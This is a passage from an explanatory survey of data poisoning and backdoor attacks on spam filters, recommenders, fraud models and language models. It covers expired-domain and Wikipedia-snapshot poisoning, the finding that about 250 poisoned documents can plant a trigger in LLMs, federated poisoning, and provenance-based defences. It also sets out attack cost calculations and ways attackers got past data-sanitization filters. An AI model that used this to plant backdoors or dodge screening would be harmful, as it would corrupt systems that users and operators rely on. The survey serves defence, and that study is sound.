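*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) again tested spam filtering on the same two mail collections, which date from 2003 and 2006. Mail has changed a great deal since then, so these tests show that a backdoor can survive in a spam filter, but not how often one would survive in a modern service.

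Recommenders built on language models, like the two that Ning and colleagues attacked, can also inherit a backdoor from a downloaded pretrained model. A bank that trains XGBoost from scratch on its own payment data avoids that risk, though it could face a similar one if it also buys a finished model from a supplier.

### Poisoning the web pages that models learn from

An attacker may not need to distribute a model, because developers of large models train them on web pages that other people control. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to be sure of getting poisoned data into such a dataset.

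Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. If the domain that hosts a picture expires, anyone can buy the domain and serve a different picture. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets they examined.

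The other method works on datasets that copy a site at fixed times. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the official copying process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before the process copies it gets the edit into the dataset, where it stays after editors remove it from the site. Any operator that retrains on a fixed schedule has a similar problem. If a mail service deletes false "not spam" reports after a day but retrains that night, the model still learns from them.

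Someone who buys an expired domain controls the picture but not its caption, which is already in the list. They can choose domains whose pictures have useful captions, but can't write new ones. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier poisoning attack as needing only 0.01% of the data, but that attack assumed control of both picture and caption. The $60 would therefore have bought enough records for the earlier attack, but not the full control over captions that it assumed.

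The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind in 2023. They warned the maintainers, who then added checks for changed pictures to six of the ten datasets.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, so bigger models require more poisoned documents. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

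The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers trained each combination of settings three times, for 72 models in total.

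The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the Llama tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The number of poisoned records seems to decide the result when honest records don't contradict them. In the gibberish tests, the clean documents didn't contain the trigger, so they gave the model no reason to unlearn what followed it. In the Llama tests, the extra clean data consisted of harmless requests. The number of harmful requests that the model learned to refuse always equalled the number of poisoned ones, so the refusals never outnumbered the poisoned examples. When honest records do contradict the poisoned ones, the attacker's share still matters, as with the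 album whose predicted rating barely moved once 400 real jazz fans had rated it. For the same reason, 250 fake accounts may not be enough to promote a product that many real customers have rated.

The backdoors also faded slowly when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data. They didn't test whether any would survive the lengthy further training that turns a language model into a product. A company that fine-tunes such a model into a spam filter would add another stage of training. It is therefore plausible that a few hundred web pages could lead to a working backdoor in a mail filter, but the evidence for each step comes from a different experiment.

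### When organisations train a model together

In federated training, participants keep their data private and send a server only their changes to a shared model, which the server averages. This protects privacy, but it lets a malicious participant alter the model directly, without tampering with training records. This would count as model poisoning in NIST's taxonomy.

Suppose a server averages changes to a model from 100 participants, and 99 of them leave one number in the model unchanged. The remaining participant, an attacker, can raise that number by 0.1 by sending a change of 10. False training records alone would probably have produced a much smaller change. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, in which 8 malicious ones were enough to make a backdoor work half the time. Ordinary data poisoning needed 400 for the same result.

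The server could look for suspicious changes, but some federated systems encrypt individual changes to protect honest participants, so the server sees only the total and can't pick out the attacker's.

*Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to recommenders that train on users' own devices. The attacker wants to promote an item only to one group, such as health supplements to older people. The attacker can't see anyone's history, so they pick items that the group would typically buy, such as medicines and walking sticks. Malicious devices use these items to imitate members of the group, and random items to imitate everyone else. They then send changes that move the supplement closer to the imitated older people in the model and further from the others.

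To score an attack, Yan and colleagues combine *E*<sub>t</sub>, which measures how often the item appears in the target group's recommendations, with *E*<sub>n</sub>, the same measure for everyone else:

$$\gamma E_t+(1-\gamma)(1-E_n).$$

With γ at 0.5, an attack that reaches 60% of the target group and 10% of the others scores 0.75. An attack that reaches 90% of both groups scores 0.5, the same as an attack that reaches no one.

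Yan and colleagues say that Spattack works well even when only 0.1% of users are malicious. One of their datasets, MovieLens-100K, has 943 users, so 0.1% is a single person. One participant among 943 contributes much more to the average than one among millions would.

Banks could also train a fraud model together without showing each other their customers' payments. The experiments on word prediction and recommendation apply to them only by analogy. In a group of 20 banks, the members would know each other and have contracts, so an attacker couldn't simply join. But one hacked or dishonest bank would make up 5% of the group, while the attacker's 8 participants in the word-prediction test made up 0.01%. Ordinary poisoning could also spread from one bank to the others. If one bank is slow to relabel disputed payments as fraud, its false "legitimate" labels affect the model that the other 19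 use.

### Mail, shops and banks compared

An attacker reusing a *scheme* has to make new records for the new system. The table compares what they would face, although individual operators differ.

| | Spam filter | Recommender | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the label | Users who press "spam" or "not spam", and the filter's own rules | Whoever clicks, rates or buys | The bank, often after a cardholder disputes the payment |
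| What an outsider can write | The text and many of the headers | An account's whole history, and sometimes reviews or item titles | The amount, merchant and time, and with more effort the device and location |
| What a record costs | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for a click, a few dollars for an account, or the product itself for a paid review | The price of a purchase, or the use of a stolen card or hijacked account |
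| When the model learns from it | At the next retraining, perhaps weekly, or at once if the filter trains automatically | At the next retraining, or at once for simple view counts | Perhaps every week or two, though the true label can arrive weeks later |
| Who notices the harm, and when | The recipient on the same day if spam gets through, but often nobody if real mail disappears | Often nobody, or a seller who loses sales | The cardholder within weeks, or a declined customer immediately |

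The first row matters most. Let *q* be the chance that a record enters the training data with the label the attacker wants. To get *N* such records, the attacker has to send about *N*/*q*. For a false click, *q* is close to 1 unless the shop detects it, because the click itself serves as the label. For a spammer who owns the receiving account, *q* is also close to 1 if the service trains on users' reports.

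For a stolen payment, *q* is much lower. If a bank's model approves 60% of stolen payments and cardholders never dispute 20% of those, *q* is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and an attacker would have to attempt about 8,300 stolen payments to get 1,000 lasting false labels. The attacker makes money from the approved payments, but each one also risks a dispute that exposes the method.

Promotion carries over well from shops to large mail services, where an outsider can open accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate. It doesn't carry over to a company whose administrator trains the filter by hand, because the spammer can't label messages there. Payment fraudsters are similarly limited, because they can't label a theft as legitimate.

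In an availability attack, the attacker can send spam that names a competitor or make stolen-card payments at a rival's shop, and the operator will often supply the damaging label by correctly marking them as spam or fraud. The scheme should therefore carry over fairly easily from mail to banks, though each record would cost much more. A recommender that learns only from clicks has no such label, so the attacker has to promote other items above the rival's.

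Slow drift attacks need false labels that nobody corrects, so they should transfer best to recommenders, where few people report false clicks. Payment fraud models come next because complaints arrive late. Spam filters are the hardest of the three to attack this way, unless spammers send the poisoned messages to their own accounts.

**Backdoors** also need a trigger, which outsiders can supply in all three systems. For a card thief, the obstacle is again getting the false label. If a fraud model needed 250 falsely labelled examples, as the language models did, and 12% of attempted thefts received that label (*q* = 0.12), the thief would have to attempt about 2,080 thefts. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, a thief with limited knowledge never got more than 114 past the bank. An employee who can edit the stored labels can falsify the label on every example (*q* = 1).

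An attacker who poisons a downloadable model does not need to control the labels in the training data of systems built on it. In Kurita and colleagues' attack, the company labelled its own messages honestly, but it used them to train a downloaded model that already contained the backdoor.

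## Recording where data came from and limiting each source

Data provenance is a record of where each training item came from, who supplied and labelled it, and what has happened to it since. If a mail service discovers that 2,000 accounts belong to a spammer, it can use this record to find everything those accounts contributed, including reports that looked harmless months ago. Without the record, the service may know that its filter learned from false reports but be unable to separate them from the genuine ones. The record also lets an operator limit how much any one source can influence the model, which helps even if nobody has noticed an attack.

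### What to record

The table shows what a useful record might hold for each system.

| | Reported message | Click | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The reporting account, its age, and the message's sender | The account or browser session, and the account's age | The card account, its age, and the merchant |
| Device or network group | Other accounts on the same device or internet address | The same | The same, or the shop's card terminal |
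| Time | When the message arrived and when the user reported it | When the shop showed the item and when the user clicked | When the customer paid and when they disputed the payment, if they did |
| Who or what set the label | A user, a filter rule or a named reviewer | The click itself | A cardholder, an investigator, or nobody yet |
| Later corrections | A reviewer overturns the report | The shop closes the account as fake | The bank accepts or rejects the dispute |
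| Transformations | Removing attachments, splitting text into tokens | Merging repeated clicks, removing known bots | Converting currencies, adding up recent payments |
| Dataset version | The training runs that used the message | The training runs that used the click | The training runs that used the payment |

In a bank's data, the label "legitimate" can mean that the customer confirmed the payment or only that nobody has complained. If the bank stores the same label for both, it can't treat them differently later. The bank should also keep the old label when it corrects a record, so that if a reviewer overturns a label in May, it can tell that the models it trained in March and April used the wrong label.

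A reported message has two sources, the sender and the person who reports it. When a spammer sends mail containing a competitor's name to a company, an honest employee may label it as spam. Limiting that employee's reports would not stop the attack, so the company would also have to limit how much of its training mail comes from any one group of senders. A spammer with a botnet can send every message from a different machine, so the company would then have to group messages by their wording.

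### A limit on each account

Bursztein advises operators to prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. Operators can cap the number of examples from each user, or give each additional example from the same user less weight.

Suppose 400,000 honest users of a mail service file two reports each, and 2,000 false accounts file 100 each. The false accounts supply 200,000 of the million reports, or 20%. If the service uses at most three reports per account, it keeps all 800,000 honest reports but only 6,000 false ones, which make up 0.7% of the total. With *H* honest reports and a cap of *c*, the number of accounts an attacker needs for a share *s* is

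$$n=\frac{sH}{c(1-s)}=\frac{0.2\times 800{,}000}{3\times 0.8}\approx 66{,}700.$$

At $2 per account, the attacker's bill for regaining 20% rises from $4,000 to about $133,000.

Real users don't all file exactly two reports, and a cap discards most of the reports from someone who carefully files 50. Decaying weights discard less. If an account's first report counts fully, its second counts half, its third a third, and so on, then 100 reports count as about 5.2. The false accounts' share is then 1.7%, which is higher than with the cap, but a diligent user's tenth report still counts a little.

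The service doesn't have to tell anyone that it has stopped counting their reports. Bursztein recommends giving attackers who probe a classifier as little feedback as possible, as late as possible. The same advice makes sense for a cap on reports, since a spammer who doesn't know about the cap may keep filing reports that have no effect.

A small share of all reports can still be a large share of the reports about one campaign. If each of the 2,000 false accounts uses just one of its three reports to mark the same campaign "not spam", and 500 honest users report it as spam, the false accounts supply 80% of the labels for that campaign.

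The service could therefore also limit groups of accounts that share a device or network. If the false accounts fall into 50 groups, and each group counts as at most five reports on any campaign, they supply 250 reports against 500 honest ones. But thousands of honest customers of a mobile network can share an internet address. If 300 of the 500 honest reporters share one, the rule counts them as five, which leaves 205 honest reports against 250 false ones, and the spammer wins the vote again.

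Per-account limits help even less in the Italian bank simulation, where an attacker with limited knowledge got only about two to four thefts per customer past the detector. A cap low enough to have an effect would discard most of the bank's honest data. Limiting the number of transfers to the same recipient might work better if the attacker collects the money in only a few accounts.

### Trust earned over time

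An operator can also give more weight to accounts whose earlier reports turned out to be right. If checks have confirmed *a* of an account's reports and found *b* of them false, a simple weight is

$$w=\frac{a}{a+10b+5}.$$

A new account starts with a weight of zero. The weight rises to 0.5 after five confirmed reports and 0.9 after 45. One false report then lowers it to 0.75, and ten lower it to 0.3. Because of the factor of ten, an account loses trust faster than it gains it.

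The operator needs a reliable way to check reports. Comparing them with the current filter's verdicts would penalise the most useful ones, because an honest user who reports a wrongly blocked newsletter is disagreeing with the filter. Human reviewers can check a sample, though they will see few reports from any one user.

Spammers can earn trust too. The 2,000 false accounts would need 90,000 correct reports in total to reach a trust weight of 0.9 each, and a script could file these by reporting other people's spam. The spammer would then use the accounts for one large burst of false reports before the checks caught up. Payment fraudsters already build clean histories in much the same way. Trust weights make the spammer wait and file useful reports first, but they don't make the attack impossible.

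### Holding records back

The burst is less useful if the operator waits before training on it. Wikipedia has a similar problem with edits that vandals make just before the official copying process reaches an article. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with partners from three other countries, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests that Wikipedia copy articles in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for somebody to review them before the copy comes out. With either measure, an attacker has to keep the false material in place for longer.

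A mail service that usually finds false reports within a day could hold all reports for two days before training on them. Shops would need to wait much longer, because half of Amazon's deletions in the fake-review study came more than 53 days after the review appeared. A recommender with a 53-day delay would have no training data on products launched in the past seven weeks. A shop might instead hold back only the records from new accounts, which would stop cheap fake accounts but not paid reviewers who use real accounts.

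Operators can also leave disputed records out of the training data until somebody settles the dispute. In the earlier example of a rival who disputes 40 purchases at a small shop, the bank would not train on those purchases, and the shop's apparent fraud rate would stay at 0.2%. But most genuine reports of new fraud also start as disputes, so the model would learn about new methods later. A bank could reduce that delay by first settling the disputes that look most like a new kind of fraud.

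### Separating the kinds of label

If the training data shows which labels came from people, which from automatic rules and which from a supplier, the operator can weight or remove each kind separately. When a filter rule turns out to be wrong, the operator can delete the labels it produced and keep the rest. The operator can also exclude labels produced by the old model.

Separate records also let reviewers check each source. Suppose a supplier provides 50,000 labels, and reviewers relabel a random 400 of them. If the supplier is wrong 6% of the time and other sources 1% of the time, the reviewers will almost certainly notice the difference. But if the supplier has falsified only 100 labels to help one merchant, the sample will contain on average 0.8 of them. The reviewers have about a 55% chance of drawing at least one, and a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. Random checks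 are therefore much better at finding careless suppliers than dishonest ones who falsify a few labels for a specific purpose.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. If anyone changes even one character, the code changes completely. An operator can link the records in a dataset by computing each hash *h*<sub>i</sub> from the record *r*<sub>i</sub> and the previous hash:

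$$h_i=\text{Hash}(h_{i-1},\,r_i).$$

Altering record 500 changes its hash and every later one, so the final hash no longer matches. An insider who controls the whole database could recompute all the hashes. To guard against this, the operator has an authorised person or machine sign the final hash with a secret key that the insider doesn't have, and keeps a copy elsewhere. Anyone can then check that the data still matches the signed hash.

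The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a signed, append-only database. Whoever revises a record should sign the new version, and a lasting change to a training example should appear as a new entry. The operator should check the database's certificate before each training run and stop the run if the check fails.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) extends the idea to the training software, the finished model and the test data. If only the training records were protected, an insider could still alter the test set so that a poisoned model passes, or replace the approved model just before release. A bank that checks the model's signature at release would notice if someone had changed the numbers representing two rare merchant codes, as in one of the backdoors Ermilova and colleagues tested.

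When a dataset lists the web addresses of pictures, its publisher can include a hash of each picture. Developers who later download the pictures discard any that don't match their hashes. This keeps out pictures substituted by someone who bought an expired domain, but it also excludes pictures that their rightful owners have only resized.

Hashes and signatures protect data only against changes made after the hash or signature is created. If a spammer's false report enters the database before the service signs it, the signature will protect the false report. A supplier can likewise plant a backdoor in a model and then sign it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise customers to ask suppliers to certify that their systems are free from *known* compromised data, but even an honest supplier could do so without having searched thoroughly.

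### People who are allowed to change labels

Access controls can stop most employees from editing training data, but a contractor who reviews spam reports has to be able to change labels. The operator can at least require a second person to approve the dataset, and can have other reviewers relabel some of the same reports without seeing the contractor's labels.

If the operator reviews a random 5% of decisions a second time, a contractor who falsifies *k* labels escapes all second reviews with probability 0.95<sup>k</sup>, which is 36% for 20 labels and 0.6% for 100. The contractor may still avoid suspicion after the first few disagreements, because a single disagreement proves little. But a backdoor like Tabdoor or CatBack can require thousands of altered records, and about 100 of 2,000 false labels would get a second review. Because each change carries the contractor's signature, the operator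 can see that the disagreements come from the same person.

An employee who edits the database directly would bypass this review. The operator therefore needs to compare the two records and keep the dataset out of training if any changed label has no matching review decision.

### Testing whether a source harms the model

Caps and weights limit each source but don't show which sources are poisoned. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a test that identifies them. The researchers believed it was the first method to use provenance to filter out poisoned data before training. It resembles RONI, the spam-filter defence that measures the effect of each new message, but it tests all the records from a source together.

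The method needs some trusted records, which people have checked or which come from a well-controlled source. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a field that the attacker can't easily forge and that will tend to put the poisoned records together, such as the device or the card account.
2. Divide the untrusted records into groups according to that field.
3. Train one model on all the untrusted records, and another on all of them except one group.
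4. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted records.
5. If the model without the group is more accurate, discard the group permanently. Then repeat the test for the next group.

A hundred poisoned records from one device have a much more visible effect together than one has alone. The method also needs less computation than RONI. With 1,000 records from ten devices, it needs about one round of training per device, while RONI needs at least one per record.

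Baracaldo and colleagues also give a version for operators who have no trusted records. It randomly splits each group's records in half between a training set and a test set. When it tests a group, it removes that group from both sets, since an attacker's records could otherwise affect the result of their own test.

Poisoned records in the test set can make a harmful data source look useful. In one example, a simple model divides numbers into two classes at about zero. Adding 30 poisoned records to 200 legitimate ones moved the model's dividing line to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training set brought the line back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the improved model's predictions didn't match the labels on the poisoned test records. Removing those records too raised accuracy to 93%, and the method then correctly identified the source as harmful.

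The main experiments used the version with trusted records. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network of devices in which some sent only honest records and others sent only poisoned ones. The table gives the accuracy of a two-class model, so guessing would score about 50%. "Honest records only" gives the accuracy that a perfect detector would achieve, and the RONI column gives results for an improved version of that defence.

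| Records per device | Compromised devices | Honest records only | No defence | RONI | Testing by source |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10% | 87.3% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 88.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 50 | 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 70 | 10% | 92.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| 70 | 30% | 93.0% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% |

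With 30% of devices compromised, testing by source greatly improved a model that otherwise did no better than chance, while RONI barely helped. But with 10% compromised and 50 records per device, testing by source did worse than no defence. The method discards a group if the model improves at all without it, so it can discard an honest device's data by chance. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes can be very harmful. Requiring a minimum improvement before discarding a group would probably prevent some of them.

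The results are also rather uneven. With half of the devices compromised and 50 records from each, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 83%, ten points higher than it reached with only 30% compromised. With 100 records per device, neither defence helped when half of the devices were compromised. These differences make it hard to predict how the method would perform in a new system.

The number of trusted records matters too. In a test with about 1,000 training records, the method needed at least 120 trusted records to be useful at all, and came close to perfect detection with 280. In another test, on handwritten digits, it did nearly as well as perfect detection with 150 trusted records, but that was more than the 120 records in the training set. An operator in that position could train on the trusted records alone.

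Baracaldo and colleagues suggest using the method on card fraud, with the card account as the source. A fraudster can misreport many details of a transaction, but not the account the card company posts it to. However, a bank with five million accounts would need about five million rounds of training, and leaving out one customer's payments would hardly change any of the models. The bank would have to combine accounts into larger groups. The thirty hijacked customers in the Italian simulation would then be scattered among thousands of honest ones, and discarding a group would remove far more good data than bad.

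The method also assumes that sources act independently. If two sources contain the same poison, removing one may change very little because the model can learn the same false rule from the other. Baracaldo and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but it arises when one spammer runs 2,000 accounts. They also considered only attacks that lower overall accuracy, so the method, like RONI, would probably miss a source that hides one competitor's bids.

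### Votes and tracing

Some newer defences guarantee that an attack below a certain size can't change the result. Most of them train many models and combine their answers, as *UTrace* (2024) explains. An operator who knows where each record came from could put all of a source's records into a single model's training set. Suppose 35 of 50 models classify a message as spam and 15 classify it as legitimate. An attacker would have to change 11 votes to reverse the verdict, so someone whose records reached ten models or fewer couldn't do it, whatever those records contained.

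This works best with a few large sources, such as data suppliers or banks that pool their records. It gives no useful guarantee against 2,000 false accounts spread at random over the 50 training sets, because each model would learn from about 40 of those accounts. Each model is also trained on only a fiftieth of the honest data, which will usually make it less accurate.

*Poison Forensics* (2021) describes a tool that starts with an input the attacker got the model to misjudge and looks for the training records responsible. The operator can then use provenance logs to find out who supplied them. For example, if a bank catches one fraudulent payment that used a backdoor, it might trace the payment to a few thousand altered records, and then to the employee who changed them.

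Somebody has to find the first case, however. A bank can learn of one from a cardholder's complaint, but a recommender's operator may never learn of one.

### Official and industry guidance

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced *AI Data Security* on May 22. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote the guide with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and companies that run critical infrastructure. The guide's ten general practices include tracking provenance, verifying hashes, signing revisions, controlling access, encrypting data and deleting it securely. It also has chapters on outside data, poisoned data and data drift, which is gradual change in the data a model receives after release.

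Most of the guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI is sensible protection against tampering with stored data, but some of it doesn't suit systems that learn from strangers. The agencies advise using data only from authoritative sources where possible, which a spam filter can't do because it has to learn from spammers. They also say operators should protect user feedback as carefully as other training data, but they don't recommend limiting how much each user can contribute.

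Their advice on telling poison from drift is also risky here. They say slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This may be true on average, but an operator who followed it would tend to dismiss a fraudster who gradually raises the size of each theft, or a seller who spreads 900 false clicks over 90 days.

They also suggest adding more clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but tests by Souly and colleagues showed that this may do little against a rare trigger.

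The industry standards aim instead to give buyers and users of data the same basic facts in the same format. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published version 1.0.0 of its Data Provenance Standards in July 2024. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 of its members wrote them, including American Express, Mastercard and Walmart. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbit lists eight areas: source, lineage (what has happened to the data), legal rights, privacy, recency, type of data, intended use and restrictions. The basic fields include an identifier, the issuer, the creation date, and where the owner stores and processes the data.

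This would help a bank that buys fraud labels from several suppliers. If the bank learned that one supplier had a dishonest employee, it could quickly find the affected tables and the period they cover. But OASIS Open's *Call for Participation*, which set up a committee in 2025 to develop the standards further, describes tags for databases, tables and columns. A mail service could keep a million user reports in one table, and a tag on that table would not distinguish a spammer's reports from anyone else's. The service needs provenance for each row to apply a limit per account.

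The committee also left the labelling of misinformation outside its scope, so users have to judge whether the data is true. The test results that OASIS Open cites measure efficiency, not whether the standards would help anyone find poisoned data. IBM, which helped to create the standards, reduced the time it spent clearing data for use, by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own.

OASIS Open had planned to publish final standards by late 2025. The draft of Data Provenance Metadata 1.0 is dated May 7, 2026, and the public comment period closed on June 12, according to OASIS Open's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). The two sets of guidance mostly complement each other. A company could use the industry fields to describe a purchased dataset and the agencies' signatures to detect later changes to it. It could then write its own rules for individual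 accounts.

### Honest origins and false data

Even a perfect provenance record can show only which customer posted a review and when, not whether the customer meant it. Paid reviewers on Amazon used real accounts and made real purchases, and the evidence against them was PayPal refunds that Amazon couldn't see.

Hijacked accounts are even harder to deal with. Baracaldo and colleagues acknowledge that someone may hack an account, but argue that the record of which account sent the data is usually still accurate. That is true, but an accurate record can make malicious data look trustworthy. If malware makes a transfer from a customer's own phone, the bank records the correct account, device and network, all with years of honest history. Giving trusted accounts more weight also makes them more valuable to steal, and would presumably raise the black-market price of old accounts.

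Operators can respond by holding back a trusted account's new records when the account suddenly changes. Delaying the records works better than discarding them, because real people also change phones, move house and take up new hobbies.

### The cost to privacy

The records that help an operator find fake accounts also show what real people read, buy and click, and often where they are. Operators have good reason to delete these records early in case they are stolen, and the law may require it. But a shop that deletes IP addresses after 30 days can't use them to connect the first and last accounts in a 90-day campaign.

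Keeping records of where data came from can conflict with the need to delete personal details, and a database that nobody can erase makes this conflict worse. NSA, CISA and FBI recognise that operators may need to delete old material from such a database. One solution is to keep personal details in a separate table and put only a code for each person in the permanent record. The operator can then delete the details without breaking the chain of hashes that links the permanent entries.

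An ordinary hash of the internet address wouldn't be a safe code, because the older and still common type of address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that tests ten million a second could try them all in about seven minutes. A hash that also depends on a key avoids this as long as the key stays secret. The operator can change the key every three months to limit how long anyone can follow a person, but then it can't follow an attacker from one period to the next.

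Anonymisation can cause the same difficulty. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend replacing sensitive details with realistic substitutes. If the software gives a customer a new substitute number in every record, the operator can no longer count that customer's records. Using the same substitute each time makes counting possible, but it also keeps a history of one person's behaviour that still needs protection.

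When organisations train a model together, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend methods that hide each participant's data from the others. These methods can also hide who supplied poisoned data. *UTrace* is part of research on tracing poisoned data to its source in this kind of private training, which may reduce the conflict between privacy and tracing.

Sharing provenance records between companies would help against attackers who spread their accounts across many of them. If someone has 2,000 accounts spread across 20 banks, each bank sees only about 100, and a bank that closes its 100 may not be allowed to give the names to the other 19. Mail services and shops face similar restrictions. Even where sharing is legal, the banks would need a way to correct mistakes, because otherwise all 20 could decline a customer's payments after one bank wrongly flagged them.

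## Checking a retrained model and recovering from poisoning

Limits on each source reduce the poison in the training data but won't keep all of it out. An operator can still catch a poisoned model by testing it before release. If a poisoned model passes the tests, the operator has to trace the damage and repair it.

### Checks before release

Bursztein advises operators to build a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, and to release a new classifier only if it classifies that dataset correctly. Outsiders must not be able to add anything to the dataset, because poison in the test mail kept DeepQuarantine's accuracy scores looking normal.

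A protected test set would easily reveal the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, but it is much less effective against a rival who wants to block one competitor's mail. If 20 of 5,000 test messages come from that competitor and the new filter rejects all 20, the overall error rises by only 0.4 percentage points. Breaking the results down by sender would expose the problem, since that sender's error rises from 0% to 100%. But if the test set contains no mail from the competitor, neither measure will reveal the attack.

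A shop can break its results down by item or seller, and a bank by merchant or customer group, but checking more groups produces more false alarms. If an operator checks 10,000 senders, and random variation alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering an alarm for each, the operator will have about ten false alarms to investigate after every retraining.

To cover senders who aren't in the test set, the operator can run the new model on live traffic while the old one still makes the decisions. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. Suppose the two filters disagree on 2,000 of a million messages, and 150 of those come from a supplier who sent 160 that day. A reviewer can see without any labels that the new model treats this supplier's mail differently. The comparison works poorly against slow drift, because last week's model has already learned from some of the poison. Comparing with a model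 from three months ago helps, although legitimate changes in the mail will then cause many disagreements too.

A bank can see immediately where its two models disagree, but may wait weeks to learn which was right. It can get an answer sooner by testing the new model on old payments whose disputes are settled, but only for older kinds of fraud.

In a staged release, the new model makes decisions for a small share of users first. If a bank starts with 1% of its customers, those whose payments it wrongly declines will complain the same day, but cardholders may take weeks to dispute a fraudulent payment. A shop could even conclude that a poisoned recommender is an improvement, because real customers may click on the falsely promoted item.

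| Check | Attack it can reveal | Attack that may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Protected test set | Dictionary spam and other broad damage | Blocking a sender who isn't in the set |
| Results by sender, item or customer group | Heavy damage to one group | Thefts scattered over many ordinary customers |
| Old and new models on the same traffic | A sudden change for one sender or item | Slow drift over many retrainings |
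| Staged release | Missing mail and declined payments | Approved fraud that nobody has disputed yet |

A backdoor can pass all four checks if nobody uses the trigger before full release. The attacker has good reason to wait, and Kaspersky's researchers avoided detection simply by choosing a date a year ahead. Bursztein gives no figures on how many poisoned models such checks have stopped.

### Screening out unusual records

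Removing unusual records before training, or outlier screening, takes less computation than Reject On Negative Impact.

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested outlier screening with a small set of trusted records. In their nearest-neighbour version, the operator splits the trusted records by label, measures how far each one is from its fifth-nearest neighbour, and sets a cutoff distance that, say, 99% of them fall within. The operator then discards any new record labelled "spam" whose distance from its fifth-nearest trusted spam message exceeds the cutoff.

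Researchers trained a simple classifier on 200 emails plus up to 40 poisoned ones designed to do as much damage as possible. Without screening, the error rate rose from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the nearest-neighbour screen set at 99%, the error rate was 11.4% regardless of the number of poisoned emails, so the screen presumably removed them all. The other four methods kept the error rate below 14%.

The test made screening look somewhat better than it would in practice. The trusted set contained 200 emails, so the operator could have trained on those and ignored the untrusted mail. The attack was also not designed to evade screening, and the most damaging records tend to lie far from real ones, which makes them easier to detect.

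Wrong labels on ordinary messages were much harder to catch. When the attacker changed labels at random, screening reduced the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%. False "not spam" reports and thefts that nobody disputes poison the data in the same way, since only the label is wrong.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past filters that screen training data. They tested the attacks on five common filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of records in each class. Older attacks failed, but the new ones raised the error on Enron mail from 3% to 24% with poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

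A nearest-neighbour filter discards isolated records, so the attacker adds many copies of a poisoned message to give each one close neighbours. Other filters measure a message's distance from the average spam or legitimate message. A 3% attack barely moves that average, so the attacker can calculate the cutoff in advance and search for the most harmful messages within it.

To speed up this search, the attacker first picks a bad model, then looks for poison that would make the defender's ordinary training produce it. One version took 27 seconds to find an attack that raised the error to 17%. A method that gradually adjusted the poison itself took 286 minutes.

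Koh and colleagues' filters learned what was normal from a mix of clean and poisoned records. Training them on a trusted set, like the one Paudice and colleagues used, would probably defeat the copying trick, because poisoned messages could no longer serve as each other's neighbours. It would do less against the other trick, since the attackers calculated some of the cutoffs from clean data. However, the attackers knew the whole training set and the test set and could choose labels, which is far more than most spammers can know or do. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert might still find the poisoned records odd.

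Newer attacks on recommenders are designed to hide in a similar way. The fake users in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) were scattered among the real ones, whereas those from an older attack formed tight clusters. The paper added 60 fake users to a film dataset and tested three defences, one that removes suspected fakes and two that change how the recommender trains. All three made the attack less effective, but it still promoted items better than older attacks did. Mao and colleagues suggest more robust training as a defence against IndirectAD but leave testing it to later work.

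Screening therefore stops careless attackers and makes attacks harder for careful ones. It works better when it looks for something attackers can't easily imitate or hide. For example, P-Scanner looks for odd text in item titles, and the Italian bank study used artificial frauds for training.

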